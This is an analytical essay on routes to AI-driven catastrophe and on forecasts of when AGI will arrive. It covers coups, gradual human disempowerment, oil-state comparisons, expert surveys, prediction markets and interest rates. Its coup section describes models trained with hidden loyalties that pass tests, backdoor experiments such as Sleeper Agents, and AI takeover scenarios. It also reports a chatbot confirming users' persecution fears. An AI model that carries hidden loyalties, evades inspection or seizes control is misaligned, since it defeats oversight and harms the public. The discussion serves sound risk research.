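AI could also help start a nuclear war over a dispute unrelated to AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. If armed forces use AI to interpret warnings and recommend responses, it might catch such errors, but it could also make new ones, and officers might trust it too much to overrule it.

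*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how five language models behave in a crisis by having each play the leaders of several countries in a simulation. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The results are weak evidence of what a current model would do when advising a real government, because the models tested are now old and a simulated war harms no one, but they do show why a model's advice needs testing before anyone relies on it.

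In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America's November coverage, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

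The promise would cover many more decisions than the 2024 one, but "involved" could mean very little. A president who has ten minutes to decide and sees only an AI system's summary of the evidence is technically in control. Petrov could overrule the computer because he had his own reasons to doubt it, which such a president might lack.

Of these dangers, a large nuclear war is the most plausible cause of a collapse. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die after such a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The estimate depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which other scientists dispute. AI development would almost certainly stop for a long time, but around three billion people would still be alive, so humanity would be far from extinct.

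### Catastrophes that do not depend on AI

Nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters could also happen without AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from many of these over the following hundred years. Existential catastrophes include extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about two outcomes. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The table gives the tournament's median estimates for the period to 2100, first for 89 superforecasters and then for experts in the relevant field.

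| Cause | Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Death of 10% of people (tournament) | Extinction (tournament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% and 8% | 0.07% and 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% and 3% | 0.01% and 1% |
| Natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.05% and 0.09% | 0.004% and 0.004% |

Both groups in the tournament thought nuclear war was more likely than an engineered pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity. Ord and the experts considered pathogens the greater danger to humanity's survival, perhaps because a disease can keep spreading after the people who released it have died. The superforecasters disagreed. They thought a pathogen was 80 times as likely to kill 10% of people as to cause extinction, while the experts thought it was only three times as likely. There are no past human extinctions that could settle the disagreement.

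The figures for engineered pathogens aren't fully independent of AI, since forecasters could consider future technology. But Ord published before the Covid-19 vaccines, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT, so neither reflects what people have since learned about AI in the laboratory.

These risks are also spread over most of a century, and AI may reach the threshold much sooner. If the experts' 8% risk of nuclear catastrophe were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, only about one percentage point would fall in each decade. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, but it would not necessarily end AI development. Its effect on AI would depend on where it happened as well as how many people died. A war that destroyed East Asia's chip factories could delay AI more than a much deadlier epidemic elsewhere.

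## Coups and gradual loss of human influence through weaker AI

People could also lose power permanently without a war or a pandemic. A small group might use weaker AI to seize a government, or companies and governments might hand so much work to AI that most people's wishes stopped mattering. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss as permanent if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to get it back. This could happen even if people were still numerous and quite rich.

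### Why coups need so many people

A coup leader needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officers to pass on orders and officials to keep the state running afterwards, and any of them can refuse. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed.

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back from using force, and 190 members got inside and voted against martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

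Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. (Davidson also discusses the argument in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).) They consider AI that is at least as good as top experts at the skills a coup needs, such as cyberattacks, persuasion and controlling military equipment. Such AI could be well below the threshold.

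Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that all 20 go along with it is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

If obedient AI did the work of 18 of them, the chance would rise to 0.9², or 81%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, as this calculation assumes they do. Naunihal Singh, who studies coups, argues that officers mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, which is why plotters rush to seize television stations. A leader with AI soldiers would have fewer people to convince.

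### Loyal soldiers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most open route to a coup is for a head of state to put AI into the army and civil service and have it obey the leader rather than the law. Each step could have a good reason, such as keeping soldiers out of danger. The AI wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the other units stayed in their barracks.

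Generals and legislators would probably notice, and armies adopt new equipment slowly. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis people often disagree about which orders are legal. Copies of one model would tend to reach the same answer, so nearly all or nearly none of them would refuse. A choice that thousands of soldiers once made separately would depend on how one company trained its model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

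Hidden loyalty is a less visible route to a coup. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a model that behaves normally in tests but secretly serves them. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Today such a plan would require many engineers to stay silent, but fewer would need to if AI did most of the research.

Experiments at Anthropic show that AI models can have hidden behaviours and that inspectors can sometimes find them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which is far simpler than plotting a coup. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams found a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The fourth could not examine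 the model's internal workings or its training data, and an army that buys AI from a company might be in the same position.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few officials or executives might control AI that nobody else has and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons. The objection is that the leading developer's rivals are usually only months behind, so courts, legislatures and opposition parties could soon have AI nearly as good. That protection would be much weaker during an intelligence explosion, and it would fail if the leading developer stopped selling its best models.

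A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of the paper, points out that leaders who replaced their human supporters with AI would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. An attempted coup could therefore turn into a takeover by the AI systems.

Most dictatorships end because rulers die, lose wars or lose the support of their guards. AI would make a coup permanent only if it removed all these dangers. It might choose and protect a successor, and AI guards might never change sides, but foreign governments could still defeat the regime in a war. A coup in a small country would therefore be a disaster for its people without ending human influence elsewhere. A coup in the United States or China could threaten human influence much more widely, since those countries lead in AI.

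### How influence could fade without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence their societies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because companies, governments and cultures can't function without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

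In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour. Businesses serve ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, that income would go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies to drive the change. Wages might rise at first, as AI made the remaining workers more productive, and fall only when it took over the last tasks. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make companies rely on AI sooner.

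This need not make anyone poorer. Suppose people own everything today, their wealth grows by 10% a year and the economy grows by 30%. After ten years they are 2.6 times as rich, but their share of the total has fallen to

(1.1 / 1.3)^10 ≈ 19%

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

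Culture depends on people to spread ideas, and an idea that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models can easily imitate it.

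*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the gradual loss of human influence begins with culture, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. It says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for that is mixed. When Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election, the users' political polarisation did not measurably change.

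Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could neglect education without losing much revenue, and AI police could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft new laws and explain existing ones.

An obvious remedy is to use one part of society to repair another, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped needing them. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* adds that each remedy sounds reasonable alone but puts more strain on another system that also needs people less and less.

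But the same connections could protect people. Voters who still had power could tax AI early, and the money could help them keep their influence over companies and the media. Kulveit and colleagues show that losing some influence could lead people to lose more, but they don't show that these losses will happen faster than people can reverse them.

### What oil states show

Some governments already live on income that their citizens don't produce. In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described them as rentier states, which receive large payments from abroad, usually for oil. These governments don't have to tax their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a small-scale example of what income from AI could do.

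*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI's output before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. The paper says most people in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010.

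In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014 both earned about $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and neither had changed rulers since the 1970s. Yet child mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers pay for welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's rulers had faced rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, so they had a strong reason to keep the population content.

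Oil doesn't reliably prevent democracy either. Smith and Waldner find in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that its harm to democracy is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and oil money may have helped keep Venezuela democratic for decades. Some political scientists still think oil has hindered democracy since the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of income that had gone to foreign companies.

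So AI income alone might do little harm to an established democracy. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. But the rulers of oil states have always needed human guards and could face a revolt. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got hospitals because their rulers feared one. A government with AI police and soldiers would have much less to fear, and no oil state has ever been in that position. The comparison with oil states may exaggerate the danger of AI income and understate the danger of AI security forces.

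### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

Kasirzadeh's example, called the "perfect storm", combines manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each might look like an ordinary social problem. Suppose that together they raise the yearly chance of a collapse from 0.1% to 1%. Over 30 years the chance of at least one collapse rises from 3% to

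1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

even though no single year looks very dangerous. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends differently from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy could keep growing and the lights stay on.

### Whether people could keep control

Davidson takes coups seriously but doubts that everyone could lose power gradually. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the companies. They could have AI invest for them, so their wealth could grow at least as fast as the economy. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. A few people would probably become very powerful, which would be bad for everyone else but would still leave humans in control.

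Owning wealth has not always been enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost influence to industrialists during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the land. Owners also need a government that protects their property. People who live only on investments depend on this protection more than workers do, because they can't replace stolen savings by earning more.

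Davidson's other main argument is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, could help them defend their interests. It could explain new laws, warn people that they were losing influence and negotiate for them. Much depends on whom a government's AI obeys. AI that serves one leader makes a coup easier, while AI that serves the institution might overrule the officials who are supposedly in charge, though those officials would have good reason to change its instructions. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi writes that people would voluntarily hand over more and more power even if AI were aligned to its users and developers.

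This disagreement is partly about values. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from AI that is better informed and better motivated than people. On that view, letting AI decide is acceptable if people would approve of the results. Someone who thinks people should govern themselves could object even if the results were good.

They also disagree about how much choice competition leaves. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year while both keep people in charge of important decisions, but only 1 point each if both hand those decisions to AI. A country that switches alone gains 5 points in the first year, and then its rival switches too. If next year's points are worth *d* times as much as this year's, holding back is better when

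3 / (1 − *d*) > 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

which means when *d* is above 0.5. Governments that care reasonably about the future could therefore both hold back. Davidson expects this kind of cooperation to be feasible because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. But it would break down if one year's advantage were enough to defeat the other side, because the loser could not retaliate later. It also requires each country to see what the other is doing.

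Davidson guesses that, if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson also expects people to have time to respond, since the process is slow. But its early stages could look like progress, with cheaper services and rising incomes, and people might have less leverage by the time they objected.

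In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for treating people as bystanders. People have resisted disruptive technology before. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so people could lose influence in one country and keep it in another. Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could change its course before the technology itself does.

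This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody fights back, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The British government used soldiers to defeat the Luddites. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when they won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months. They succeeded because the studios still needed them, and people would lose that leverage as AI improved. So resistance is likely to work best early, when the harm is still hard to see.

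### Attempts to measure it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching several indicators:

| Part of society | Why it needs people | What researchers could track |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Labour's share of GDP; spending by AI without human approval |
| Culture | Creating and passing on ideas | Share of popular content made mainly by AI; close relationships with AI |
| Government | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security |

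None of these measures power directly. Labour's share could fall while voters kept full control of the government, and laws could become complicated for reasons unrelated to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even within the armed forces, the idea still needs a formal definition. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that tests of human oversight can miss the reasons institutions fail to act, such as fear of legal liability.

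*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, looks at individuals. It used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' fears of persecution or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted sending them and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

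Among conversations rated by users, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain it. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models to win approval could make the problem worse. But people who rely on Claude for something like writing a love letter can still vote, strike and own property. The study gives a reason to worry about dependence on AI, but very little information about whether humans are losing control of society as a whole.

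### Whether this would count as a transformation

A coup that gave one country a dictator for twenty years would be a harm that came before any transformation. But if AI made the regime impossible to remove and let it dominate other countries, the coup itself would be the transformation, even if no system had passed the threshold of outperforming human institutions.

Gradual loss of influence would begin as a series of ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and less responsive governments. If completed, it would be global and permanent, and would also count as a transformation. But weaker AI might not be able to complete it. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI becomes a better choice than people in almost every role, and a large population of such systems might be close to outperforming whole institutions. The process could therefore start years before AI outperforms institutions and finish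 afterward. People who still had wages, votes and armies when AI reached that threshold would be in a much stronger position to decide what to do with the new systems.

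## Forecasts from experts, panels and markets

How long people have to prepare depends on how soon AI outperforms human institutions. Nobody can measure that date in advance, so researchers collect forecasts. They survey AI specialists, question the same panel repeatedly, and look at what people are willing to bet in prediction markets. Small differences in the question can change the answer by decades.

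### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median expert also gave a 75% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level.

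Katja Grace has since led much larger surveys. Some of the 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A different group, chosen at random, estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

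This makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. (Language models drafted most of that review.) But both questions told people to ignore adoption and consider only feasibility. A likelier explanation is that the two questions made people think of different work. "Every task" may suggest short exercises like those in benchmarks, whereas people answering the occupations question had just been thinking about surgeons and truck drivers.

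Ordinary workers show a similar gap. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among staff at Anthropic, which published the survey, the figures were 91% and over half. Those employees know the newest models well, but they have a stake in the company's success.

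Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached or for the chance that it will be reached within a set number of years. Differences like this can shift the result by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment. For example, if three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%, and neither is obviously the right summary.

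The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. These recent results don't fit the common criticism that AGI always seems to be about twenty years away. An older study did find that pattern in past predictions, which tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were made.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. More than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems each worth $1 million. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years.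 If the solution is right, it came less than two years after the survey, when the researchers had expected it to take about 30.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is following the same people for three years, which can show whether individuals are changing their minds more easily than separate surveys can. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers.

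The most useful results for dating AGI come from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI had to meet two conditions to count as AGI:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
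- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is roughly

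0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition, in which AI outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who used that definition would probably have chosen a later date.

Asking whether the panel will *agree* adds another difficulty, because sceptical panellists could withhold their agreement for years after AGI arrived. An earlier LEAP question caused more serious confusion. It asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had matched a given scenario, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. If everyone were certain that progress would be moderate but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, the answer for "rapid" would be 20%, even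 though nobody expected rapid progress. The institute later corrected the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Wave 8 also asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. The top two levels roughly match what this report calls transformative, so the experts put the chance of a transformation by 2040 at about 35%. Their answers on AGI imply only

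0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2039. One figure is an average and the other comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. But some experts seem to expect weaker AI to transform the world before AGI arrives, unless they simply answered the two questions inconsistently.

The panel's expectations of AI have risen. Among people who took part in both Wave 1 and Wave 8, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Panelists still disagree a lot. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

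The panellists soon appeared to have underestimated short-term AI progress. METR tracks the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

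Wave 8 ended before that autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its predicted dates may already be outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other harms.

### Metaculus and betting markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, which is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date. The site counts an AI system as AGI if the same system can do all of the following:

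- convince expert judges that it is human in a two-hour conversation that includes text, images and sound
- assemble a complicated model car with suitable robot hardware
- score at least 90% on average in a wide-ranging exam
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews

Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus definition a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. That is true of the office work it covers, since no item requires AI to do anyone's job. But it is harder to meet than LEAP's definition in one respect, because it requires assembling a model car and LEAP's excludes physical work. If robots still struggled to handle small parts, the Metaculus criteria could go unmet for years after AI had transformed research.

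People who bet real money have a stronger reason to be careful, but markets handle distant events badly. Suppose a contract pays $1 in seven years if AGI exists by then, and a safe bond pays 4% a year. Even a trader who was certain of AGI should pay no more than

1 / 1.04^7 ≈ $0.76

because the bond would turn 76 cents into a dollar anyway. The price would then look like a 76% chance. Some markets avoid this by paying interest on bets, but a trader who expects AGI to make money unimportant, or to kill everyone, still has little reason to bet.

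### What interest rates could show

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that a much larger market already holds a forecast. People lend money because they expect to want it later. If they expected AI to make them far richer, they would have less reason to save, and if they expected it to kill them, they would have no reason at all. In both cases lenders would demand higher interest. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

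*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

where *ρ* is how much people prefer having money now, *g* is the growth they expect in their spending, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it is 31%.

The effect is much smaller if people only think such growth is possible. Suppose lenders see a 20% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. A ten-year loan is then worth 20% less to them, so they want an extra

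ln(1 / 0.8) / 10 ≈ 2.2

percentage points a year. A 20% chance of ten years of explosive growth has nearly the same effect, about 2.0 points, since an extra dollar matters little to someone who has become 14 times as rich.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from real interest rates below 2% on long-term US government bonds that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. This is reasonable evidence that investors weren't confident of an early transformation, but weaker evidence that they gave it no chance, because real rates can easily rise by two points for other reasons. The real rate on ten-year US bonds rose by more than three points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

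The argument also assumes that lenders expect to share in the growth. Workers who feared losing their jobs to AI would save more, which would push interest rates down. Investors may also not have thought about the possibility of such growth. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who knows better could profit by betting on higher rates. However, that could mean waiting years for other investors to agree.

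### Individual forecasts in autumn 2026

Some of the best-known forecasters expect AGI far sooner than the panels do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines AGI as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

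DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding standard called "Minimal AGI", meaning an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. In November, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%. Legg was already predicting in 2011 that AGI would arrive in about 2028, so his date is not a reaction to recent news. Both forecasters can see results that outsiders can't, but they also work for a company that benefits when investors expect AI to become powerful soon.

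*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several forecasts that changed after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and warns that AI could take over within six to 12 months, though he doesn't predict that it will. He has spent years working on AI safety and wants developers to pause until it improves. In 2023, he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of the Sun's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

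Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano for a podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. In mid-2025 he guessed 2032 for an easier milestone, AI that learns on the job as easily as a person. Patel has invested in AI start-ups. The AI Futures Project also updated its model in November. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in *Defense One*, covers experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

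These forecasts support each other less than they seem to. Several were made in response to the same assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in it. The people involved also talk to each other. If METR's estimate turned out to be too high, several of the forecasts would probably move back at the same time.

Other specialists expect a much longer wait. Ege Erdil, who wrote about explosive growth with Besiroglu, has argued that AGI is several decades away, even though he has a stake in AI as a co-founder of Mechanize, which makes training tasks for AI models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on a different approach, and would benefit if investors agreed with him. Both took these positions before the results of autumn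 2026.

### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, but people have made many short-term forecasts about AI. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which used the same definition. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on who is asked, as well as on how the question is worded.

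| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

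The forecasters predicted most of the benchmark results well but underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate in their benchmark forecasts than the rest, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whose AGI date is right. Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, disagree mainly about what a high benchmark score implies about an AI system's ability to do real work.

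Todd, who has written about AI forecasts for years and takes part in LEAP, reviewed forecasts from a wider range of people over a longer period of 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel predicted, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

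Todd's early forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, which Todd attributes to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that low benchmark scores often grow exponentially, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

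Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, counting only one of five settled predictions as correct. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and its grades don't distinguish a prediction that came true six months late from one that was completely wrong.

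Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Fast benchmark progress is therefore compatible with the views of economists who expect a slow transformation.

Skill at forecasting in general doesn't seem to have helped much with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that the institute had asked in 2022 on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI won one in July 2025.

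AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question that summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. But these were questions that could soon be settled. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Much of what people want to know about AGI is conditional in this way.

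### Which milestones people forecast

Almost all of these forecasts compare AI with one person at a time. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat a good professional in each occupation, but not a well-run firm. AI Impacts asked about "every task", which might include designing an airliner, but its comparison with "human workers" probably made respondents think of individuals.

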